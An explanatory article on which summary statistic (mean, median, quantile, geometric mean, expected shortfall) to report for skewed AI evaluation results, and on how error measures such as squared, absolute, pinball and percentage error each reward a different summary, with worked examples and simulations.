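# Mean, median or quantile: choosing the summary to report for skewed AI evaluation results

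## What a single reported number says about a skewed set of results

In an AI evaluation, someone runs an AI model on a set of prompts or tasks and assigns each result a value, called the outcome. The outcome may be a harm rating, the number of tokens (word fragments) used, the factor by which the model sped up a program, or a pass or fail. A full evaluation produces hundreds or thousands of outcomes, but the published result is usually one number, often reported alone. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 reports of fairness results and found that 21 gave a point estimate with no measure of variability.

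When outcomes are spread symmetrically around a centre, the mean and the median are equal, so it matters little which one an evaluator reports. Many outcomes are skewed, with most runs giving small values and a few giving very large ones. The mean can then be several times the median, and the ranking of two models can depend on which statistic the evaluator reports.

### The levels of an evaluation

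Outcomes vary for several reasons at once. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of an evaluation as random draws from a large unseen population and writes the outcome on question $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the average the model would reach over endless repeats of that question and $\epsilon_i$ is the deviation of one particular run. The two sources of variance add: $\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma_i^2]$, with $\sigma_i^2$ the variance between repeats of question $i$. Neither part is negligible. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions across many evaluations and found that variation between repeated answers typically exceeded variation between questions.

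Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds three levels to these two: prompt wording, sampling temperature (a setting for how random the model's answers are) and the judge model. On 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%. The shares depend heavily on the test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, Messing attributes about 80% to differences between questions. Tasks may form another level above the prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) uses $M$ tasks with $N$ training runs on each, so a result is a grid of $M \times N$ outcomes.

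Evaluation software summarizes results one level at a time. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) framework, first combines the repeated runs of each prompt and then combines the prompts, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains. It averages the repeats by default, but UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* also lists the median, the most common value and the maximum. lm-evaluation-harness keeps only the first repeat by default, according to its *scoring and metrics* documentation. The reported score therefore depends on a software setting, even when the evaluator leaves it at the default.

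An aggregate score can also stay nearly the same when many individual results change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an AI judge unchanged on the same prompts and responses moved the aggregate by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts.

Readers also need to know which population the number describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the work.

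### The summaries and their formulas

A functional is a rule that turns a distribution of outcomes into one number. Let $Y$ be the outcome of a randomly drawn run, with large values being bad, as they are for harm.

The mean is the sum of the outcomes divided by their count, $E[Y]$, or $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$ for $n$ observed runs. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the outcomes does not exceed, which in exact form is the smallest such value,

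$$q_\alpha = \min\{x : P(Y \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The median is the 50% quantile, $q_{0.5}$, and the 90th percentile is $q_{0.9}$. The geometric mean is the exponential of the mean logarithm, $\exp(E[\log Y])$. For $n$ runs, this is the $n$-th root of the product of the outcomes, all of which must be above zero.

The interquartile mean is the mean of the middle half of the outcomes, after the lowest and highest quarters have gone:

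$$2\int_{0.25}^{0.75} q_u \, du.$$

Agarwal and colleagues recommend it as a compromise, since a few outlier tasks can dominate a mean, while a median stays put even if nearly half the tasks drop to zero. Expected shortfall looks only at the bad end. It is the average of the worst share $\beta$ of outcomes,

$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\int_{1-\beta}^{1} q_u \, du,$$

and it also goes by the names CVaR (conditional value at risk) and tail value at risk. The integral follows Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, with the sign reversed because they treat low values as the losses.

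### Two models in opposite orders

Suppose model A gets a harm rating of 1 on 95 of 100 runs and a rating of 100 on the other 5, while model B gets a 3 on every run.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Less harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 3 | A |
| Interquartile mean | 1 | 3 | A |
| Geometric mean | 1.26 | 3 | A |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 3 | A |
| Mean | 5.95 | 3 | B |
| 99th percentile | 100 | 3 | B |
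| Expected shortfall, worst tenth | 50.5 | 3 | B |

The mean for A is $(95 \times 1 + 5 \times 100)/100 = 5.95$, and the five bad runs account for 84% of the total. The worst tenth of A's runs consists of five runs at 100 and five at 1, which average 50.5.

Whether a quantile is a cautious choice depends entirely on its level. A is ahead at every level below 95%, and B is ahead at every level above it. At exactly 95%, the result depends on the convention used. The formula above gives 1, while a variant that requires $P(Y \le x)$ to be strictly greater than $\alpha$ gives 100.

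A common shortcut for computing expected shortfall averages all outcomes at or above the quantile, $E[Y \mid Y \ge q_{0.9}]$, but it can give the wrong value. For model A, the 90th percentile is 1 and every run is at or above 1, so the shortcut returns the plain mean, 5.95, instead of 50.5. Acerbi and Tasche show that such formulas agree for continuous distributions but can differ when many outcomes share one value. This matters in practice because harm ratings on a coarse scale have many ties.

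Every row in the table is correct. Someone who will make a single request gets less harm from A 95 times in 100. Someone responsible for the total over 1,000 runs should expect 5,950 units from A and 3,000 from B, if the units add up. The mean relies on that condition because it treats one rating of 100 as equal to a hundred ratings of 1. If A's bad runs had been rated 41 instead, the two means would tie, and on a scale that stops at 10, A would have a mean of 1.45 and look better than B. The median and the other quantiles need only the order of the outcomes. Stretching or squeezing the scale without reordering anything moves a quantile to the matching point on the new scale and never changes which model has the lower one.

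In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) rated eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and rescaled each prompt's harm $H$, a number between 0 and 1, to roughly $-\log(1-H)$. Raising the harm from 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the rescaled value, from 2.3 to 4.6. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower mean harm than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.449 against 0.463) but a higher average over the worst 5% of prompts (3.782 against 3.499).

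This reversal occurs in real data, but it is modest. It is the only one among the 55 pairs of models in their results, and Abhishek and colleagues caution that their resampling intervals cannot separate some closely ranked models. Models that do badly on average in this test nearly always do badly in the tail too.

### Skew, heavy tails and bounded outcomes

A distribution is skewed when one tail is longer than the other. The usual measure is the third standardised moment, $E[(Y-\mu)^3]/\sigma^3$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and about 4.1 for model A.

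A distribution has a heavy tail if $P(Y > y)$ falls more slowly than any exponential, which means that $e^{ty}P(Y>y)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. Rare, extreme outcomes can then dominate the total. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, is a fairly mild case. Its geometric mean equals its median, and its mean is larger by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which is 7.4 when $\sigma = 2$.

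Power-law tails are worse. In a Pareto distribution with smallest value 1, $P(Y>y) = y^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the tail parameter. At $\alpha = 1.1$ the median is 1.9 and the mean is 11. At $\alpha \le 1$ the median is still well defined, but, as *Forecasting* (2020) notes, there is no finite mean for the average of the observed runs to converge to.

Evaluation outcomes usually have a ceiling, such as the top of a rating scale or a token budget. When they have both a ceiling and a floor, the mean is always finite, the tail cannot be heavy in the strict sense, and the mean and median differ by at most half the range. The results can still be skewed: Model A's fall on a scale from 1 to 100, and their mean is six times their median. If the ceiling is far above the typical run, an evaluator with a few dozen runs faces much the same difficulty as with a truly heavy tail.

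*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) examines severe resource consumption in twelve language models. This behaviour is rare under ordinary prompts but costly when it happens, and average-case evaluation does not reveal it. The mean of the full distribution would include these events, but the average of a small sample misses them if none of the sampled runs contains one.

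A bounded rating may also represent a consequence with no obvious bound. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) points out that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 but the payoffs attached to them do not, so a small error in the probability can mean a large error in the payoff. A harm scale that ends at 10 has the same weakness if the incidents rated 10 differ in damage by factors of a thousand, because no summary of the ratings can recover that difference.

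### Pass/fail outcomes

Let $Y$ be 1 if a run shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the probability that a run on a given prompt fails in this way. The mean of $Y$ is $p$. The median is 0 for every $p$ below one half and 1 for every $p$ above it, so a prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs has the same median as one that fails 400 times in 1,000. The 90th percentile is just as coarse, since it is 0 up to $p = 0.1$ and 1 beyond. Expected shortfall over the worst tenth is $10p$ until it reaches 1, so up to that point it is only a rescaled mean. The mean describes the distribution of $Y$ completely, because $p$ determines all of it, including the variance $p(1-p)$.

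The distribution of failure probabilities over prompts can then be skewed too. Two models tested on 1,000 prompts can both have a mean failure rate of 0.1% when one fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt and the other always fails on one prompt and never on the other 999. Their highest failure probabilities are 0.001 and 1, respectively.

One run per prompt gives little help in telling such models apart, since each should produce about one failure. Miller's decomposition explains why. For pass/fail outcomes it reads

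$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + E[p_i(1-p_i)],$$

where $p_i$ is the failure probability of prompt $i$ and $\bar p$ is their average. The left side depends on the average alone, however the $p_i$ spread around it. To learn about the spread, an evaluator has to run the same prompts repeatedly.

The spread of results matters most when a model is heavily used. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that evaluations must account for tails over both inputs and outputs, because harmful answers that are rare for a given prompt would still occur at deployment scale. A prompt with a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 would probably show no failures in an ordinary test, but ten million runs would produce about 100.

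The way an evaluator combines repeated runs can distort even a simple failure rate. If a model has a 10% chance of failing each time it runs a prompt, and each prompt is run five times, averaging the runs gives an expected failure rate of 10%. Taking the most common outcome for each prompt gives 0.9%, because at least three of the five runs must fail for the prompt to count as a failure. Taking the maximum, so that any failure counts, gives 41%.

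Using a threshold to turn graded outcomes into pass/fail ones also changes which summary of the distribution is reported. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports two numbers for the same 615 questions: the average share of grading criteria that an answer satisfies, and the share of questions where an answer satisfies all of them. A model that meets nine out of ten criteria on every question would get 90% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while a model that meets all ten on four questions in five, and none on the fifth, would get 80% on both. Reporting a rate above a threshold is closely related to reporting a quantile, since the share of runs with harm above $t$ is at most 10% exactly when the 90th percentile of harm is at most $t$.

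### The choice of summary and the choice of error measure

Whether an evaluator should report the mean, the median or another quantile depends on how the number will be used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators explain why a metric suits the decision at hand, what alternatives they considered, and how they weighted and aggregated the results.

When someone predicts the number in advance, checking the prediction against outcomes requires an error measure, a penalty $S(x, y)$ for stating $x$ when the outcome is $y$. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that asking for "some" forecast and then applying "some" error measure is not meaningful, because the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median minimizes expected absolute error. If the request doesn't specify a summary, two forecasters who both know model A's distribution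 perfectly could give different answers, 5.95 (the mean) and 1 (the median). An error measure can test either answer once the evaluator has chosen a summary, but it can't determine whether that choice should reflect typical harm or total harm.

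## How an error measure determines which summary it rewards

Absolute error rewards stating the median, and squared error rewards stating the mean. Model A gets a harm rating of 1 on 95 of 100 runs and 100 on the other 5, so its median is 1 and its mean is 5.95. Other error measures reward other numbers, such as 100 if an evaluator divides each absolute error by the stated number.

### Consistent scoring functions

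Statisticians call the penalty $S(x, y)$, for stating $x$ when the outcome is $y$, a scoring function. Let $T$ be a functional, such as the mean, and let $F$ be the distribution of the outcome $Y$. The scoring function is consistent for $T$ if, for every $F$ in some class of distributions and every number $x$,

$$E_F[S(T(F), Y)] \le E_F[S(x, Y)].$$

No number has a lower expected penalty under the distribution $F$ than $T(F)$. The scoring function is strictly consistent if every other number has a higher expected penalty. Strictness matters because a penalty that is always zero is consistent for every functional but gives no reason to report one number over another. A functional is elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent scoring function.

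The theory developed across several fields. According to Gneiting, Savage worked out in 1971 which penalties make the mean the best number to state. Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis, on incentives for better cost forecasts, gave a general method for finding such penalties. That same year, Murphy and Daan, writing on weather forecasts, introduced the word "consistent" for an error measure that fits the directive a forecaster has received. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting's 2011 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* combined this work and added new results.

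### Squared error, absolute error and pinball loss

For squared error, let $\mu$ be the mean of $Y$ and split the miss into two parts, $x - Y = (x - \mu) + (\mu - Y)$. Squaring gives a cross term, $2(x-\mu)(\mu - Y)$, whose expectation is zero because $\mu - Y$ averages to zero. What remains is

$$E[(x-Y)^2] = (x-\mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The variance does not depend on $x$, so the best choice is $x = \mu$. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) gives an equivalent proof, in which the excess penalty for stating $x$ instead of the mean is $(x-\mu)^2$.

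For absolute error, consider what happens when the stated number rises by a small amount $h$. Each outcome at or below $x$ is now $h$ further away, and each outcome above it is $h$ closer. The expected penalty therefore has the slope

$$P(Y \le x) - P(Y > x) = 2F(x) - 1,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of outcomes that do not exceed $x$. The slope is negative while fewer than half the outcomes lie at or below $x$ and positive once more than half do, so the minimum is at the median. The distance to the outcomes above has no effect on this argument. Moving model A's bad runs from 100 to 1,000,000 would leave the best number at 1.

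To reward another quantile, the penalty has to treat overshooting and undershooting differently. The pinball loss at level $\alpha$ does this:

$$S_\alpha(x, y) = (\mathbb{1}\{y \le x\} - \alpha)(x - y),$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. Overshooting costs $1-\alpha$ per unit and undershooting costs $\alpha$ per unit. At $\alpha = 0.9$, stating a number that is too low by one unit costs nine times as much as stating one that is too high by one unit. The slope of the expected penalty is now

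$$(1-\alpha)F(x) - \alpha(1 - F(x)) = F(x) - \alpha,$$

which changes sign at the $\alpha$-quantile. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the median returns as a special case.

Applied to model A, the average penalties for three candidate numbers are:

| Error measure | Stating 1 | Stating 5.95 | Stating 100 | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 4.95 | 9.41 | 94.05 | 1 |
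| Squared error | 490 | 466 | 9,311 | 5.95 |
| Pinball loss, level 0.9 | 4.46 | 4.70 | 9.41 | 1 |
| Pinball loss, level 0.99 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.94 | 100 |

In the first row, stating 1 is exactly right on 95 runs and off by 99 on five, for an average error of 4.95. Stating 5.95 is off by 4.95 on 95 runs and by 94.05 on five, for an average error of 9.41. In the second row, the error from stating 5.95 is the variance, 466, and stating 1 adds $4.95^2 = 24.5$ to it.

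The absolute-error row separates the candidates much more clearly than the squared-error row. Reporting the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the absolute error, while reporting the median instead of the mean raises the squared error by only 5%. Most of the squared error comes from the variance, which stays the same whatever number is reported.

At level 0.95, the expected pinball loss is 4.70 for every number from 1 to 100. All of these numbers are 95% quantiles of model A, so the loss is still consistent, but it can't single one out because the distribution has no unique 95% quantile.

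### The two families of scoring functions

Squared error is one of many scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. Take any convex function $\phi$, meaning one whose graph never falls below its tangents, and let the penalty be the height of the graph at $y$ above the tangent drawn at $x$:

$$S(x, y) = \phi(y) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(y - x).$$

These are the Bregman functions. Ziegel (2025), in *Point predictions and elicitability*, gives a short proof that they reward the mean. The outcome enters the last term only linearly, so taking expectations replaces $y$ by $\mu$ there, and the excess penalty for stating $x$ rather than the mean is

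$$E[S(x,Y)] - E[S(\mu,Y)] = \phi(\mu) - \phi(x) - \phi'(x)(\mu - x).$$

The right-hand side is the height of the graph at $\mu$ above the tangent at $x$. It can't be negative, and if $\phi$ is strictly convex it is zero only at $x = \mu$.

With $\phi(y) = y^2$ the formula gives squared error. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for actuaries and data scientists, lists several other error measures of this form, including the Poisson deviance $2(y \log \frac{y}{x} + x - y)$ and the gamma deviance $2(\log \frac{x}{y} + \frac{y}{x} - 1)$. On model A the gamma deviance averages 9.44 when the stated number is 1 and 3.11 when it is 5.95. It rewards the same number as squared error but separates the two candidates far more clearly, because it depends on the ratio of the outcome to the stated number, not their difference.

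For pass/fail outcomes the mean is the failure probability, so this family also includes the usual penalties for probability forecasts, such as the log loss and the Brier score, which is squared error applied to a probability.

Quantiles have a family of their own, the generalized piecewise linear functions:

$$S(x, y) = (\mathbb{1}\{y \le x\} - \alpha)(g(x) - g(y)),$$

where $g$ is any increasing function. This is the pinball loss after a change of scale. Since quantiles move with the scale, the best number to state remains the same. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $g = \log$, for example, the penalty is half the absolute difference between the logarithms, and the median is still the best answer.

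Under mild smoothness conditions, no other scoring functions are consistent for the mean or for a quantile, apart from changes that make no difference, such as adding a term that depends only on the outcome. Savage proved this for the mean, and Gneiting credits Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000) for quantiles. The reasoning, which Gneiting calls Osband's principle, is easiest to follow for the mean. Let the outcome be $a$ with probability $p$ and $b$ otherwise, and let $x$ be the mean, so that

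$$p(x-a) + (1-p)(x-b) = 0.$$

If $x$ is also the best number to state, the slope of the expected penalty must vanish there. Writing $S'$ for the derivative with respect to the stated number,

$$p\,S'(x,a) + (1-p)\,S'(x,b) = 0.$$

Both equations can hold only if $S'(x,a)/(x-a)$ equals $S'(x,b)/(x-b)$. Since $a$ and $b$ were arbitrary, the ratio can't depend on the outcome, so $S'(x,y) = h(x)(x-y)$ for some function $h$. Integrating this gives the Bregman form with $\phi'' = h$. For a quantile, $\mathbb{1}\{y \le x\} - \alpha$ replaces $x - y$, and integrating gives the piecewise linear form with $g' = h$.

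An evaluator can use these results to check which summary a custom error measure rewards. If the measure fits neither form, it rewards something other than the mean or a quantile. A measure that fits one of the forms rewards the corresponding summary, although two measures of the same form can still rank imperfect forecasters differently.

### Finite moments and heavy tails

Consistency is defined by comparing expected penalties, so those expectations must be finite. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean only if the outcome has a finite second moment, $E[Y^2] < \infty$. A Pareto distribution with tail parameter 1.1 has a mean of 11 but an infinite second moment. Its expected squared error is infinite for every forecast, so a forecast of 11 scores no better than a forecast of 2.

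A Bregman function that grows more slowly avoids the problem. Gneiting uses $\phi(y) = y^2/(1+|y|)$. For outcomes that are never negative, the formula then works out to

$$S(x,y) = \frac{(x-y)^2}{(1+x)^2(1+y)},$$

a penalty that grows in proportion to $y$ when $y$ is large, instead of to $y^2$. It is strictly consistent whenever the mean is finite. No penalty can do better than that, since a distribution without a finite mean has nothing for a forecaster to state.

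Absolute error and the ordinary pinball loss require a finite first moment, $E|Y| < \infty$. The quantile itself requires no finite moments. A piecewise linear function with a bounded $g$, such as $g(y) = y/(1+y)$ for outcomes of zero or more, is strictly consistent for any distribution with a unique quantile at the chosen level.

These conditions are less restrictive when the evaluator only compares two stated numbers on the same runs. The difference in absolute error between stating $x_1$ and stating $x_2$ never exceeds $|x_1 - x_2|$, however extreme the outcome, so its expectation is finite even if the mean is infinite. For squared error the difference is

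$$(x_1 - y)^2 - (x_2 - y)^2 = x_1^2 - x_2^2 - 2(x_1 - x_2)y,$$

and its expectation requires only a finite mean.

The same formula explains why squared error is unreliable in small heavy-tailed samples. The difference in average squared error between two stated numbers depends on the data only through the sample mean, so squared error favours whichever number is closer to it. In a test of model A with 20 runs, the chance of no bad run is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. The sample mean is then 1, and the evaluator concludes that 1 stated the mean perfectly and 5.95 stated it poorly.

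Ratings and capped token counts have finite moments of every order, so they always meet the moment conditions for strict consistency. But when the cap is high, a few runs can still account for most of the penalty. If someone reports model A's mean, the five bad runs contribute 95% of the squared error and exactly half of the absolute error.

### Squared error on logarithms rewards the geometric mean

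A common response to skewed data is to take logarithms before measuring error. This changes the functional. The penalty $(\log x - \log y)^2$ is squared error between $\log x$ and $\log y$, so the best value for $\log x$ is the mean of $\log Y$, and the best number to state is

$$x = \exp(E[\log Y]),$$

which is the geometric mean. For model A it is 1.26, against a mean of 5.95.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove the general rule that, for a one-to-one transformation $g$, the penalty $(g(x) - g(y))^2$ rewards $g^{-1}(E[g(Y)])$, the mean on the transformed scale converted back to the original one. With square roots, for example, the penalty rewards $(E[\sqrt{Y}])^2$, which is 2.10 for model A. The rule also covers penalties that transform only the outcome $y$ or only the prediction $x$. If an evaluator takes logs of the outcomes but forgets to take logs of the predictions, the penalty becomes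 $(x - \log y)^2$, which rewards $E[\log Y]$ rather than $\exp(E[\log Y])$. Taking logs of only the predictions gives $(\log x - y)^2$, which rewards $\exp(E[Y])$.

Zero has no logarithm, so analysts often add a constant $b$ to every outcome before taking logs. The error measure then rewards reporting $\exp(E[\log(Y+b)]) - b$, so the choice of $b$ changes which summary is best. With $b = 1$, model A's best number rises from 1.26 to 1.43, and as $b$ grows it approaches the ordinary mean.

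Quantiles behave differently. Absolute error on logarithms belongs to the piecewise linear family, so it still rewards the median. A forecaster who is asked for a median can therefore work on whichever scale is convenient.

The effect is large in practice. Fissler and colleagues fitted several models to 82,017 workers' compensation claims to predict the mean cost of a claim. One was an ordinary least-squares regression on the logarithm of the cost, with its predictions converted back to the original scale. On held-out claims, those predictions were too low by about 11,000 per claim on average. A version with a correction factor was off by only about 100. Converting back from logarithms gives something close to a geometric mean, which is well below the mean when costs are as strongly right-skewed as these, so multiplying it by the number of claims badly understates the total cost. An evaluator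 who predicts compute costs from a regression on log tokens would face the same problem.

### What percentage error and relative error reward

Absolute percentage error, $|x-y|/y$, divides the miss by the outcome. Relative error, in Gneiting's terminology, divides it by the stated number, $|x-y|/x$. Percentage error is popular outside academia. In the four surveys of businesses and organisations Gneiting collected, 9% of respondents used it in 1982 and between 44% and 52% did in the three later surveys.

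Percentage error and relative error are both weighted absolute errors, so Gneiting's theorem on weighted scoring functions applies to them. If a scoring function is consistent for $T$, multiplying it by a weight $w(y)$ gives one that rewards $T$ of a different distribution, whose density is proportional to $w(y)f(y)$, where $f$ is the density of the outcome. Percentage error has the weight $1/y$, so it rewards the median of a distribution in which small outcomes count for more. Relative error can be written as $y \cdot |1/x - 1/y|$. The second factor is consistent for the median, so with the weight $y$ it rewards the median of a distribution in which large outcomes count for more.

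For model A, percentage error gives the 95 good runs a total weight of 95 and the five bad runs a total weight of 0.05, so it rewards reporting the weighted median, 1. Relative error, despite its similar name, gives the good runs a total weight of 95 and the bad runs 500. Its weighted median is 100, so it rewards reporting the opposite end of the scale.

The spread is even wider for a heavy-tailed distribution. Suppose the tokens that a model uses per task follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 1,000, and the natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2. The best number to state under each error measure is then:

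| Error measure | Formula | Best number of tokens to state |
|---|---|---|
| Squared percentage error | $(x-y)^2/y^2$ | 2.5 |
| Absolute percentage error | $\lvert x-y\rvert/y$ | 18 |
| Absolute error | $\lvert x-y\rvert$ | 1,000 |
| Squared error on logarithms | $(\log x - \log y)^2$ | 1,000 |
| Squared error | $(x-y)^2$ | 7,390 |
| Pinball loss, level 0.9 | $(\mathbb{1}\{y \le x\} - 0.9)(x-y)$ | 13,000 |
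| Relative error | $\lvert x-y\rvert/x$ | 54,600 |
| Squared relative error | $(x-y)^2/x^2$ | 403,000 |

All eight answers come from the same distribution. A team that scored its token forecasts by percentage error would reward a forecaster for predicting 18 tokens per task, even though the average task uses more than 7,000.

An evaluator of harm ratings might want errors on severe runs to count for more and so multiply the squared error by the outcome, giving $y(x-y)^2$. By the weighting theorem, this penalty rewards $E[Y^2]/E[Y]$ instead of the mean. For model A, that would move the target from 5.95 to 84.2, though the evaluator would believe that only the emphasis had changed.

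### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting built a simulation to show that mismatched error measures can produce absurd rankings. The quantity to forecast is the daily value of a volatile asset, $Y_t = Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_t^2$. The variance changes from day to day according to

$$\sigma_t^2 = 0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2 + 0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05,$$

so a wild day tends to lead to more wild days. The long-run average of $\sigma_t^2$ is 1.

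Three forecasters each state one number a day. The statistician knows the process and the current variance and states the true conditional mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always states 5, and the pessimist always states 0.05. Gneiting later adds a fourth, Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge and also knows which error measure will apply, so he can state the best number for each. The average penalties over 100,000 days were:

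| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Among the first three, the statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist, who has learned nothing about the asset, scores best on absolute error and percentage error, and the optimist scores best on relative error.

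The absolute error result is the most surprising, since 0.05 is far from any sensible summary on most days. It arises because the square of a normal variable is heavily skewed. The outcome's conditional median is only $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, and the outcome falls below its conditional mean $\sigma_t^2$ on about 68% of days. The statistician, who states the mean, therefore overshoots on most days and has an expected absolute error of $0.968\,\sigma_t^2$. Stating zero every day would give an only slightly larger error of $\sigma_t^2$. The pessimist's 0.05 does slightly better than zero, which is enough to give it a lower expected error than the statistician's forecast on days when $\sigma_t^2$ is below about 1.2. The statistician does better on more volatile days, but not by enough to have the lower average error over all days.

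The pessimist and the statistician both state numbers well away from the median, on opposite sides of it, and absolute error penalizes them almost equally. The margin of 0.01 between them is therefore not a sign that the pessimist has any skill. Mr. Bayes has the same information as the statistician but states the median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, which lowers the error to 0.86.

Percentage error divides by the outcome, which is sometimes so close to zero that the penalty becomes enormous. The expected penalty is infinite for any positive forecast, and the averages in the sample are roughly proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast of 5 is 100 times the pessimist's 0.05, and the optimist's average penalty is also about 100 times as large. Mr. Bayes forecasts 0.0000000001 and gets an average penalty of 1.00. Under relative error, high forecasts do well because they enlarge the divisor,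 and Mr. Bayes forecasts $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$.

Ziegel ran the same simulation again and found the same order of forecasters under all four measures, but some error values changed much more than others. The statistician's absolute error was 0.95 instead of 0.97, while the squared error was 3.75 instead of 5.07 and the percentage error was smaller by a factor of 13. The formula for the process gives an exact expected squared error of $2E[\sigma_t^4]$, which is about 11.1. Even 100,000 days produced less than half of that, because rare runs of extreme days account for much of the expectation and a typical sample contains too few of them. Squared error is the right measure for a forecaster who states the mean, but its average over a sample can be a poor estimate of the long-run penalty.

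The asset process is an extreme case, and one could suspect that mismatches matter little for milder skew. A simulation by Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, suggests otherwise. They simulated the time until a product fails, in months, as the sum of three random waiting times. One forecaster knows the first two waiting times and the correct distribution of the third, which is exponential with a mean of 1. Another knows the same two but wrongly believes that the third has a mean of 0.5. Over 10,000 cases, the average penalties were:

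| Number stated | Error measure | Correct forecaster | Mistaken forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Squared error | 0.987 | 1.229 |
| Mean | Absolute error | 0.729 | 0.706 |
| Median | Absolute error | 0.686 | 0.754 |

When both forecasters state their means and the evaluator uses absolute error, the mistaken forecaster wins by a statistically significant margin. The true median of the third waiting time is 0.69. The correct forecaster adds 1 to the known part and the mistaken one adds 0.5, which is closer to 0.69. The correct forecaster wins if both state medians instead, or if the evaluator scores their means by squared error. A forecaster who underestimates a right-skewed quantity can therefore benefit when means are scored by absolute error, because the underestimate partly cancels the gap between the mean and the median.

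### Announcing the error measure or naming the functional

Gneiting proposes two remedies. In the first, the evaluator announces the scoring function in advance, and each forecaster works out the number that minimizes the expected penalty under their own distribution. In the second, the evaluator names a functional, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and scores the answers with a function that is consistent for it, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting that functional. Either remedy is enough, because the scoring function determines which functional to report, and the functional determines which scoring functions are consistent for it.

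Under either remedy, an evaluator still should not apply several error measures to one number if they reward different functionals. Gneiting gives the example of the US Census Bureau, which planned to compare its population estimates with the 2010 census using five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Its staff could not design one set of estimates to minimize both. For forecasting competitions, Gneiting recommends letting participants submit a separate number for each functional. An evaluator can use several error measures if all of them are consistent for the functional named.

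The first remedy suits an evaluator who knows how much harm each error does. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, advise using the actual losses as the scoring function. Suppose a task runs out of tokens halfway through, and each missing token does nine times as much harm as a reserved token that goes unused. The penalty is then the pinball loss at level 0.9, up to a constant, so the 9-to-1 ratio determines that the number of tokens to request is the 90% quantile.

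Costs are rarely so clear, but preferences between concrete errors can stand in for them. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for single temperature values without specifying either a functional or an error measure. When the bureau later wanted to compare those forecasts with automated ones, a team had to decide what the public would count as a good forecast. They settled on two preferences:

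- Five errors of 1°C are better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C.
- An error of 9°C and a perfect forecast are better than an error of 8°C and one of 4°C.

Absolute error violates the first preference, with averages of 1 and 0.8, and squared error violates the second, with averages of 40.5 and 40. The team chose Huber loss, which satisfies both. It is quadratic for errors up to a threshold, here 3°C, and linear beyond it.

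Huber loss rewards a number between the median and the mean, and the threshold determines where. For model A, a threshold of 3 gives 1.16, a threshold of 50 gives 3.63, and any threshold of 94.05 or more gives the mean, 5.95. By choosing a threshold, the bureau's team therefore chose a functional too, although they started from examples of errors. The choice of threshold probably changes the best forecast only a little for temperatures, which are not very skewed, but it could change the best summary by a factor of five for harm ratings like model A's.

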